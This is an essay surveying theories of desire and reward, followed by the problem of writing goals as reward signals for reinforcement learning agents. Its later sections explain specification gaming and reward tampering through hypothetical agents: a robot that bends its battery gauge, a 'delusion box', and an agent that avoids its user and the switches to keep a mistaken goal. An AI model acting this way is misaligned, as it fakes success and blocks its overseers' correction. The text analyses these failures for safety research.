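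Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory in 2004, and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it in 2014. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that, on this theory, to desire something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. A reward here is whatever triggers a kind of learning in which the brain keeps comparing the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and learns from the difference. The mother desires her daughter's flourishing if her brain is organised so that representing the girl as flourishing counts towards the reward received. She has this desire even while asleep, because her brain is still organised that way when it isn't representing her daughter.

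The signal makes her daughter's flourishing a reward for the mother, but her desire is about what her brain represents, which is her daughter, not the signal. Similarly, a fear of dogs may consist partly of a racing heart, but it is still a fear of dogs. A mother who turns down the dishonest letters is choosing the thing she desires, which is her daughter's flourishing.

Arpaly and Schroeder's main argument is that the reward system causes what we expect desires to cause, namely actions, feelings and thoughts. In a passage Haas quotes, they say that states of the reward system are the unfamiliar essence of desire, just as H₂O is the unfamiliar essence of water.

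Leonard Katz doubts this reasoning in his review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person wants and has usually earned, whereas in psychology it is an event that reinforces behaviour. A theory of reinforcement could therefore explain rewards in the psychological sense without explaining what wanting is. Schroeder could answer this objection by relying on what the reward system causes instead of on the word "reward". But Katz also points out that about 14% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal has some prospect of controlling them. The signal therefore doesn't track only whether things are going as the animal wants.

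Katz also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Schroeder counts only stable desires as intrinsic. Because the desire for food comes and goes, he treats it as a means of satisfying a constant desire to keep blood sugar and similar variables near their set points. Katz thinks it is a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child wants for its own sake when reaching for a roll. Katz is surely right, since the set point may explain why the roll is attractive without being what the child wants.

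### Expected reward and received reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong ones. He imagines Marge, who finds the idea of frogs' legs disgusting, tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer hadn't wanted that bar since childhood. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire and that Homer did want the bar. He concludes that to desire something is for the reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding.

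Arpaly and Schroeder can answer both cases. Marge might always have wanted food that tastes like chicken, without knowing that frogs' legs do. Homer might have wanted a certain taste and been wrong about where to find it. Neither explanation is absurd, because people often don't know exactly what they want.

Homer resembles the rats that had tasted a drink only when thirsty and kept working for it when they were no longer thirsty. The reward they expected guided their behaviour. If a desire is supposed to explain what an animal tries to get, Pober's theory handles this case better.

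Pober also argues from timing. A desire has to cause action before the agent gets what it wants, but the brain registers reward only afterwards. However, the disposition to find something rewarding exists before the action and could have shaped the expectations that now drive it, which weakens the argument. Pober replies that a momentary desire is just a standing desire that has become active, so both must belong to the system that predicts reward. Someone who thinks standing desires work indirectly, through learning, can reject that step.

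Arpaly and Schroeder reject Pober's version because predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober answers that the desire that tomorrow be sunny in Boston has the same content as the belief that it will be, and that this content can be true or false. If the day is cloudy, a person should give up the belief but not necessarily the desire, and that is how the two differ. A prediction of reward could therefore serve as a desire if the brain uses it to guide action.

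The two versions differ on the case of a woman who expects to feel nothing for her baby and then adores her. On the original theory, she may have wanted this child's happiness before she realized she did, while on Pober's she came to want it. They also differ on addiction. Drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be. Arpaly and Schroeder don't count the extra motivation as part of the desire, and so think addicts are less to blame for acting on it. Pober does count it, so on his version addicts can't be excused on this ground, though they may be on others.

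Haas objects that the reward theory covers only what people want for its own sake. It leaves out the mother's desire to find a piano teacher, which she has only because lessons might help her daughter. Haas proposes that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, consciously or not. On this account, the mother assigns expected value to finding a teacher and reward to her daughter's flourishing. This covers more desires, but it still doesn't explain why her brain treats her daughter's flourishing as a reward.

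### Reward as an innate response

De Font-Reaulx uses the term nativism for the view that the brain has a short, innate list of rewards and punishments, and that everything else matters only because it leads to them. He finds this view implicit in much neuroscience. The list would include high-calorie food, sex and injury, while a $20 bill would be a secondary reinforcer. The view fits the standard learning equations, which need a stable signal triggered by fixed events. It is also easy to see how evolution could have produced the list.

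If nativism is right, a mother values her daughter's flourishing because it predicts primary reinforcers, such as physical affection now or food and safety in old age. De Font-Reaulx objects that love and science would then be mere means to such reinforcers. Psychological hedonism, the theory that everyone ultimately pursues their own pleasure, faces the same objection. A dying mother may spend her last months arranging her daughter's education, although she won't live to enjoy the benefits.

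A nativist can reply that value persists after the conditions that produced it have gone, and that the dying mother might be like an overtrained rat. But unlike such a rat, she responds to changes in the value of the outcome. If she learned that the school was making her daughter unhappy, she would look for another one. The nativist could say instead that the stored value belongs to the daughter's welfare, not to any particular action. But a value that is based only on prediction should fade when the prediction keeps failing, and many parents go on caring about a grown child who brings them nothing but expense and worry.

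Some hedonists avoid the objection by changing the role of pleasure. Katz notes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Moritz Schlick explained action by the pleasure a person takes *now* in the thought of a future event, and that thought may be unselfish. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, similarly analyses desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. The dying mother acts because she enjoys the thought of her daughter as a happy adult, and she doesn't need to expect any later pleasure. This seems right, but it makes pleasure part of what drives her, and her aim is still her daughter's happiness.

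Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes how an inborn list could give rise to a new object of concern. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, who starts with inborn responses to companionship and displays of athletic skill. The fan watches games with his father and friends and becomes attached to the team, which then becomes a source of reward signals itself. Sripada suggests that the brain might form such an attachment by inferring a hidden cause behind a set of rewarding experiences.

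Parental love could develop in the same way. A baby's smile, smell and warmth may be rewarding from birth, and the mother's brain may then become attached to the particular child who provides them. The child's welfare can then be rewarding even when it brings the mother nothing else. Sripada's account therefore keeps nativism's inborn mechanisms but drops the claim that every other aim serves food, sex and safety. It also implies that a person's aims can't be inferred from the inborn list alone, since the fan would have become attached to another team if he had grown up elsewhere with the same list.

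### Reward as progress towards an acquired goal

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask where an animal's reward function comes from, since nobody assigns reward values to its sensations. According to Haas (2023) in *The Evaluative Mind*, they propose that people adopt goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, which work like the body's set points, and that reward is a by-product of measuring the distance to the goal. De Font-Reaulx attributes a similar view to Molinaro and Collins (2023). In a seminar with the same title as the paper, Juechems (2020) added that an agent has many goals at once and that the usefulness of an action varies with time and context. A single fixed reward function covering all of this would often be impossible to define, so the agent has to generate reward itself.

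This is close to how the mother would describe herself. Her goal is for her daughter to flourish, and the new friend is rewarding because the friendship brings that goal closer. The view also explains why she rejects the dishonest letters. Her brain can compute reward only from what she believes, so the letters would please her once she had been deceived. But when she chooses, she compares the two futures, and only one meets her goal.

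De Font-Reaulx objects that the view doesn't explain where goals come from. If people learn their goals, learning them requires a standard for ranking goals, and on this view a goal is supposed to provide that standard. The mother might have adopted her goal because it served an earlier one, but then we have to explain the earlier one too. We have to stop either at an inborn goal, which brings back nativism, or at a goal that nothing explains.

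Sripada argues that this limit applies to any agent built on reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent's reward function assigns more reward to cheese than to grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But it can't choose grapes knowingly and competently, because the reward function determines what counts as a success. Learning changes the agent's estimates and policy by testing them against the reward function, so it can't also test the reward function.

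He considers several ways round this:

- **Learning the reward function.** A second reward function could choose among candidates for the first. But a designer, or evolution, would then have to fix the second one in advance.
- **A more abstract aim.** We could reward an agent for doing whatever morality requires, and leave it to work out what that is. But another agent might start with the aim of doing whatever serves its selfish interests. It could understand a moral argument perfectly well and still have no motive to follow it.
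- **Learning from evidence.** People who start with different degrees of belief can converge on the truth if they see enough evidence and don't rule anything out at the start. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would similarly converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to an agent's value estimates, which do change. What corresponds to the reward function is the standard of accuracy by which we score beliefs, and this stays fixed.

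Sripada concludes that such an agent, whether machine or person, can't be truly responsible for the bad things it does. His argument is convincing as long as "competently" means "so as to maximise the reward function". But by that standard the CoinRun program was making a mistake when it ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, although it was competently pursuing a different goal. A fixed reward function limits what an agent can learn to count as success, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will come to pursue it.

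People might also acquire goals through learning that reward doesn't guide. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points out that an animal could learn that one event predicts another even if it couldn't tell good outcomes from bad. Attachment might work partly like this. In that case, the mother wouldn't have learned to love her daughter through reward, so there would be no earlier goal to explain. We would still need to know why a process with no goal tends to leave parents caring for their children rather than for something else around them.

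### Dennett's argument for selection

Daniel Dennett argued in a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (reprinted in Dennett (1981), *Brainstorms*), that the explanation of purpose must always end in some process of selection. Psychology has to explain intelligence, he wrote, so it can't rely on an unexplained intelligent component. Natural selection meets this standard for the design of bodies because it needs no one to foresee what will work. Thorndike's law of effect meets it for behaviour because an animal produces responses more or less arbitrarily, and reinforcers preserve the useful ones.

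The reinforcers also come from evolution. Ancestors whose inborn reinforcers happened to accompany food, water, sex and bodily well-being left more descendants than those whose reinforcers accompanied something useless.

People don't learn everything by trying it out. A mother comparing two schools can imagine her daughter at each and reject one without enrolling her. Dennett explains this as selection inside the head. The brain generates possible actions, and an "inner environment" strengthens some and weakens others before the person acts. Experience can also improve this inner environment.

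He argues more generally that all real learning involves generating candidates and testing them. If someone imposes a better design on a system from outside, the system hasn't learned anything. If the system was already bound to produce that design, the real design work happened earlier. In any other case, something arbitrary enters the process, from within the system or from its surroundings. The result will be an improvement more often than by chance only if the system can reject bad contributions, and it has to do this using design it already has.

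Godfrey-Smith doesn't think this covers all learning. In classical conditioning, an animal that regularly hears a bell before food starts to prepare for food when it hears the bell, without having to try out several responses and keep the best. He also thinks Dennett makes inner testing look too easy. A real inner test has to work out what an action would lead to, which may require understanding cause and effect. Filtering actions by past experience isn't enough, since classical conditioning can do that.

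A weaker form of Dennett's argument survives the point about conditioning. Natural selection is the obvious source of the animal's way of preparing for food. Selection may therefore be needed to explain why learning is useful at all, even if not all learning is itself a process of selection. Selection also explains why parents attach to babies and not to furniture, since ancestors who attached to babies had more surviving descendants.

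This ends the regress, because natural selection doesn't need a goal. But it doesn't settle what the resulting goal is about. Dennett notes that a selecting mechanism in the brain can respond only to physical features, so it works only if those features normally go with a useful role. He then says a brain state has content because of the role it normally plays in a well-designed system. But several descriptions of that role may fit equally well. For example, the state that makes a mother care for her daughter normally helps to keep the girl smiling, to make her life go well and to pass on the mother's genes. In our ancestors these effects usually went together, and while they did, selection couldn't favour one description over another.

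Natural selection can explain why people are capable of parental love, but we can't infer from this what a particular parent wants. An adoptive mother, for example, can want her daughter to flourish just as much as any other parent does, although this does nothing to spread her genes. It would be odd to say that she has misunderstood her own desire.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own view is that reward signals are evidence of value, and he compares them to signals from the eye. The brain uses the pattern an object produces on the retina to represent how far away the object is, and this representation is about the distance, not the retina. Likewise, the brain uses the reward signal an event produces to estimate how valuable the event is. He calls this "basic value", and thinks that an agent tries to obtain it rather than the signal.

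On this view, the mother's pleasure at her daughter's laugh is evidence that the girl's life is going well in a way that matters. If the mother learns that the girl was pretending to laugh, she can discount that evidence. The dishonest letters are worthless for the same reason. An agent that produced its own reward signals would be giving itself misleading evidence, like someone who creates an optical illusion and then believes it. Other information can also change a value estimate directly. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

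The formal version adds a hidden parameter, $\theta$, to the standard theory. It determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent never observes $\theta$. It receives an observation $o$, such as a reward signal, and updates its degree of belief $b$ in each possible $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta)\;b_t(\theta)$$

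Suppose the mother's brain starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that an afternoon with friends has a basic value of 1 or that it has a basic value of 0. Her daughter comes home from a friend's house, and the mother feels a glow. The chance of a glow is 0.8 if the afternoon had value and 0.2 if it didn't. The first hypothesis now has a probability of 0.8, so the mother's estimate of the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second glow would raise it to about 0.94.

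The brain doesn't have to do these calculations. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can reach the right values if it uses the observation in place of the reward. In simple settings where the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, it is enough that the signal be right on average:

$$\mathbb E[\,o\mid s,a,s'\,]=u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true value of the hidden parameter. A signal that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low is good enough, because the errors cancel out over time.

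An agent can't learn basic value from a signal that always errs in the same direction. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If a slice of cake has a basic value of −1 but produces a signal that averages +1, its learned value approaches +1, and eating more cake only makes the estimate more stable. Similarly, a child usually smiles when given sweets, so a mother who learned only from smiles would grow increasingly certain that her daughter needed sweets. She could correct this only with another source of evidence, such as a dentist, and only if she was open to the idea that smiles can mislead.

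It isn't clear what makes one value of $\theta$ the true one. We can say that sweetness misleads an agent about health because we have assumed the agent's basic value is health. Without that assumption, the same signal could be good evidence about the value of sweetness. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, as the quantity that controls motivation. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy.

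This avoids committing to real values in the world, but it weakens the comparison with perception. A retinal signal can mislead us about distance because the object really is at some distance. If nothing is holy, there is no fact about how holy Kurt's actions are, so his signals can't be right on average, and the proof that learning reaches the true values doesn't apply to him. An evidentialist could say that natural selection determines what the signals are evidence of, but this would bring back the problem of the adoptive mother.

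De Font-Reaulx also holds that nothing is valuable simply as an end or simply as a means, because every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. This may seem to imply that the mother cares about basic value and only incidentally about her daughter. He can answer that her estimate of value can aim at accuracy and still be about her daughter, just as a belief that it is raining aims at truth but is still about rain. Unlike the reward theory, his view leaves this estimate open to revision. A mother might well accept evidence that she was wrong about what makes a child's life go well. It is much harder to imagine evidence that her daughter's life going well didn't matter, but on this view such evidence could change what she wants, unless her brain had ruled out that possibility from the start.

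## Whether a designer can write a goal as a reward signal

Someone who builds a reinforcement learning agent has to choose what the agent is rewarded for, whereas a mother doesn't choose what her brain treats as rewarding. A designer who wants a clean floor or a delivered parcel has to express that goal in numbers. This can go wrong in several ways before the agent has learned anything.

### The reward hypothesis

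Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

On one reading the hypothesis is true but trivial. If the goal is for the agent to take a particular action in each state, the designer can give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. But a designer who already knows the right action in every state hardly needs an agent that learns. This reward also treats every mistake as equally bad, whereas most people would rather a robot arrive late than fall down the stairs.

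Bowling and colleagues therefore treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. The goal favours one policy over another if, from some point on, the histories it tends to produce are always the better ones. Bowling and colleagues then look for a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest step, that ranks all policies in the same order. They proved that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

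- **Completeness.** For any two histories or gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
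- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility, $u$. These four are enough for the designer to reward the agent, at each step, by the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, which both the agent and the designer may be unable to remember.

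The fifth axiom removes that dependence. If $t\cdot A$ is the future $A$ with the step $t$ put in front of it, the axiom requires

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,]$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. It follows that $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$, so the utility of a history is a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The discount can vary from step to step, so even a goal that passes all five tests may not fit a single fixed discount factor.

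The hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals. How much this matters depends on whether anyone has good reason to want a goal that breaks one of the axioms.

### A light on in exactly one room

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found very simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent with two states and two actions has to take each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might walk through room A and then room B, and in each room either switch the light on or leave it off. The designer wants exactly one light on and doesn't mind which.

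Let the reward in room A be $a_1$ for switching the light on and $a_0$ for leaving it off, and let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the same for room B. The robot has four possible policies:

| Room A | Room B | What the designer wants? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | $a_1+\gamma b_0$ |
| Off | On | Yes | $a_0+\gamma b_1$ |
| On | On | No | $a_1+\gamma b_1$ |
| Off | Off | No | $a_0+\gamma b_0$ |

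The totals for the two good policies add up to $a_1+a_0+\gamma(b_1+b_0)$, and so do the totals for the two bad ones. The good policies therefore can't both earn more than both bad ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. For example, with $\gamma=1$, a reward of 1 for a light in A and 1 for darkness in B gives the first good policy a total of 2, but the second good policy earns 0 and both bad policies earn 1.

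This goal breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot has lit room A, the designer wants room B dark; otherwise, the designer wants it lit. Under the axiom, adding the same first step to two futures can weaken the designer's preference between them but can't reverse it.

The designer can fix this by adding a memory to the state, so that "in room B with A lit" and "in room B with A dark" count as different situations. The robot can then earn 1 for the right choice in each. A reward can therefore capture the task, though not if it depends only on the present room and action. The designer still has to notice what the robot needs to remember.

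For small, fully known environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists. They used it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The exact proportions mean little, because the tasks people want aren't random. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may be unable to write the reward in advance.

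Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. In it, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in what the agent would do in a state it can never reach. No reward can separate the two, but the designer seems to lose nothing by this, because both policies lead to exactly the same events, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

### Caution, constraints and keeping options open

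Many ordinary goals involve caution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists represent caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows, such as its square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

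A designer can't make an agent cautious just by changing the rewards so that their total equals this utility, because the right reward for a step depends on what came before. If the agent's total is 0, a step that adds 16 raises the square root of the total from 0 to 4. If the total is already 9, the same step raises the square root from 3 to 5, an increase of only 2. A Markov reward has to be the same in both cases. Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard cautious utilities across all possible histories. Adding the running total to the state solves this problem too.

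They also studied goals that combine several rewards, such as speed and safety for a self-driving taxi. A single reward can rank policies as the designer does only if a fixed weighting of the separate rewards can. A single reward therefore cannot express putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties, or judging the taxi by whichever of the two it does worse on. It also generally cannot express maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

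A constraint of this last kind breaks the independence axiom. Suppose a fast route scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, a slow route scores 4 and +1, and staying parked scores 0 and +1. The designer wants the most speed with an average safety score of at least 0. Between the two routes, the taxi should take the slow one. But if each route is combined with an even chance of staying parked instead, the fast option averages 5 for speed and 0 for safety. It then meets the constraint and beats the slow option, which averages 2 for speed.

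In this case the axiom may be a better guide than the goal. A limit on average safety lets the taxi make up for dangerous trips by staying parked on other days, and few passengers would accept that. A designer who noticed this might well change the goal. But the axioms can't settle every such case. A designer who puts one aim strictly before another, for instance, isn't obviously confused.

Other goals concern what an agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. For any one known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalize them. But no single reward expresses this goal in every environment, and to make the list, the designer must already know what the agent was supposed to learn for itself.

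Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly, not just to pick out the best one. This high standard is reasonable because a robot in a complicated world will hardly ever find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. Their results don't mean that machines can't learn these tasks. Researchers have algorithms for ranked aims, constraints and some kinds of caution, but these algorithms don't maximise the expected total of a single Markov reward.

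Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field relies too heavily on the hypothesis. They object especially to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone may be unable to say whether happiness or justice matters more, or how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast, and this isn't the same as finding them equally good. A designer who writes a reward has to assign numbers anyway. The researchers don't reject reward, but they want designers to know what they give up by using it and to consider other ways of describing goals. They also concede that "dogma" is an unfair word for a hypothesis that has guided so much successful work.

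Modern agents construct their own descriptions of their situation, and these may never contain everything relevant from the past. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that in such cases maximising reward isn't enough and that agents also need a drive for "coherence", a good fit between agent and environment. They propose to express this drive by making reward a complex number, with the imaginary part representing relations that ordinary reward leaves out. Complex numbers have no natural order from less to more, so an agent can't simply maximise them. The idea is a sketch for a new kind of agent, and it is too early to tell whether designers would find such goals easier to write.

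### Paying an agent for more than the objective

Even if the designer's objective fits the axioms and the designer has found a reward that expresses it perfectly, that reward may be the wrong one to give the agent.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached reward as something that evolution or a designer selects. In a later paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out what they call the optimal reward framework. It keeps apart two functions that the standard theory treats as one. The designer has an objective, $F$, which scores the agent's whole history, and the agent learns from a reward, $R$. The best reward is the one that leads this particular agent to the best history by the designer's standard:

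$$R^*=\arg\max_R\;\mathbb E\,[\,F(h)\mid \text{the agent learns from } R\,]$$

The average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself. For evolution, $F$ is reproductive success.

One of their examples was a simulated animal that can be hungry and thirsty. In a simpler version with invented numbers, the animal lives in a corridor with food at one end and water three steps away. The designer cares only about how many meals it eats, but it can't eat while thirsty. It is now thirsty and next to the food. To eat again, it has to walk three steps to the water, drink, walk three steps back and take a bite. That takes eight steps, counting the drink and the bite as one each.

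Suppose the animal can plan only four steps ahead. If the designer rewards only meals, at 1 each, every plan the animal can consider earns 0, and it has no reason to go to the water. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each step that ends with the animal not thirsty. The best plan is then to walk to the water and drink, which earns 0.1. Once the animal has drunk, a meal is only four steps away. If the effect of the drink lasts long enough, going back to eat earns 1.4, compared with 0.4 for staying by the water. Without the added reward, the animal would starve, even though its reward would match the designer's objective exactly.

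An animal that could plan eight steps ahead wouldn't need the extra reward. For a perfect planner, no reward can improve on the designer's objective, and some will make its behavior worse. If the reward for relieving thirst were large enough, the animal would leave its food early to drink. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's limitations as well as the designer's objective, and a designer who improves the agent may have to change the reward.

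Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-chosen internal rewards help because they make up for what the agent can't do. The practical difficulty is finding those rewards. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they observe that earlier methods for finding them made no use of what an agent experiences during its lifetime, and they propose adjusting the reward as the agent goes along.

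The potential-based bonuses that Ng and colleagues studied also help an agent to learn, but they leave the best policy unchanged. The optimal reward framework allows a reward whose perfect maximiser would disappoint the designer, as long as the actual agent does well with it. Using such a reward is risky if the agent later becomes more capable.

The framework also suggests why animals might have drives. A rat that valued only surviving offspring would have to work out how a drink today affects its descendants, which no rat can do. It doesn't need to if it finds relief from thirst rewarding in itself. On this view, what a rat finds rewarding differs from what evolution selected for partly because rats can't foresee such distant effects.

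### A robot and its battery gauge

A reward that depends on an agent's internal state has its own weakness, because the agent may be able to change that state directly. For example, a robot might earn a reward each minute equal to its battery reading, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Its designer wants it to stay charged so that it can work.

The robot starts with 20% charge and uses one percentage point a minute. A charger ten minutes away can fill the battery within a minute and keep it full. The robot can also spend a minute bending a contact in the gauge, after which the gauge always reads full. The table shows the total reward from each of three plans over an hour, depending on whether the gauge stops when the robot's battery runs out or has its own power supply.

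| Plan | Gauge dies with the robot | Gauge has its own power |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the charger and stay there | 51.45 | 51.45 |
| Bend the contact and do nothing else | 19 | 60 |
| Bend the contact, then charge | 60 | 60 |

If the gauge loses power when the robot does, the robot's best plan is to bend the contact and then keep its battery charged, because an empty battery would end its rewards. If the gauge has its own power, the robot has no reason to charge, and the program goes on recording a perfect score even when the battery is flat.

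The honest plan in the first row isn't what the designer wanted either, because the robot never leaves the charger and so does no work. This is specification gaming, in which the agent earns high reward by an unintended route without interfering with the signal itself. Bending the contact is reward tampering, which changes the mechanism that produces the signal. The designer could fix the first problem by adding a reward for work, but that wouldn't fix the second, since the robot might be able to fake the record of its work too.

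*Reward Function Design* gives a similar example from animals. Evolution could build a brain that reacts badly to the sight of a large spider, but it has no direct way to detect a nearby spider that is out of view. If the penalty depended only on sight, a person could stop it by closing their eyes. The post suggests that human brains avoid this by producing real reward signals in response to beliefs as well as sights, so a person who knows the spider is still there stays uneasy.

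*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the input to its reward function, as the robot does with its gauge, or with the function itself, for instance by rewriting the line of code that turns a reading into a reward. People often call both kinds wireheading, after experiments like those in which Olds and Milner's rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains. The comparison is loose, because the experimenters had wired the bar to the rats' brains and put the rats next to it.

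Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme case that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined in 2011. A very capable agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function, and so controls everything that the function receives as input. If the agent's only aim is to maximise the reward it receives, it is hard to do better than a box that supplies perfect inputs. But if the agent receives only the same inputs as its reward function, faking them also deprives it of accurate information, which it may need to keep the rewards coming. An agent with its own separate view of the world doesn't have this problem.

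The argument concerns what would earn the most reward, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on such a reward will try to tamper. The agent may never discover the contact in the gauge, or it may have learned to seek something other than reward. Everitt and colleagues noted that the agents of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering, though language models have since cheated in related ways.

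Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested something close to the battery example. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned rewards in the style of Keramati and Gutkin for reducing three needs, which it could do by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs the agent also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the button reduced successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none.

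This outcome is surprising because the button couldn't give much reward. Under this kind of reward, an agent can never collect more relief than the drive it started with, which here was 0.75. Finishing the task in 17 steps gave about 0.98. An agent could also press the button, collect the 0.75 and still finish. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, and in every layout some way of finishing gave more reward than any way of not finishing. So the reward favoured solving the task, but agents with the button failed to learn how.

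"Wireheading" may be too strong a word for these failures. The agents' choices stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to learn much than like addiction. Still, a reward can have the right optimum and strictly limit what tampering can gain, yet work worse than no extra reward. In one version of the first task, agents learned in 11 of 20 runs with the finishing reward alone, but in only 1 of 20 when they also had the needs and the button. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run, but a designer can add that penalty only if they know where the button is.

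### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might have no reason to rewrite its reward function if it predicted the outcome of each plan and scored that outcome with its current reward function, rather than predicting how much reward it would receive. If the robot's current function rewards a charged battery, a plan to replace that function and then let the battery run down gets a low score. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change their own code.

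They illustrate it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but by mistake the agent's reward function starts out paying +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also reach two switches that change the function directly. The best plan depends on how the agent scores its plans:

| How the agent scores plans | What it does |
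|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for the effect of later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent in the middle row protects a mistaken goal because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which is a loss by its present standard. People sometimes do something similar for good reasons. *Reward Function Design* mentions people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, and alcoholics who take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

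The agent in the last row plans as if its reward function would never change, so it has no motive to prevent or seek a correction. Its function is corrected only because its route happens to take it past the user. The result also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the reward function affects nothing else in the world. If other people could read the function, an agent might want to change it to appear more trustworthy.

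None of this prevents the robot from bending the contact in its gauge. Its reward function still rewards a high reading, and the bent gauge produces one. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to solve this problem by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. The robot knows that its battery will keep running down after it bends the contact, so it would score the plan by the falling charge. *Reward Function Design* attributes the same solution to the human response to spiders.

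The designer then has to write a reward function that can read the robot's beliefs, which may be stored as thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. If the function misreads them, it may reward the wrong belief. The robot also needs evidence about its charge that doesn't come from the gauge, or it may never form an accurate belief about its battery.

### Reward as evidence of what the designer wants

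A more ambitious remedy is to stop treating the signal as the goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent tries to achieve whatever its user wants. It doesn't know exactly what that is, so it uses the user's actions as evidence. De Font-Reaulx's theory of human motivation has the same structure, but in that theory it was unclear what could make an estimate of value correct. Here the estimate is correct if it matches what the user wants.

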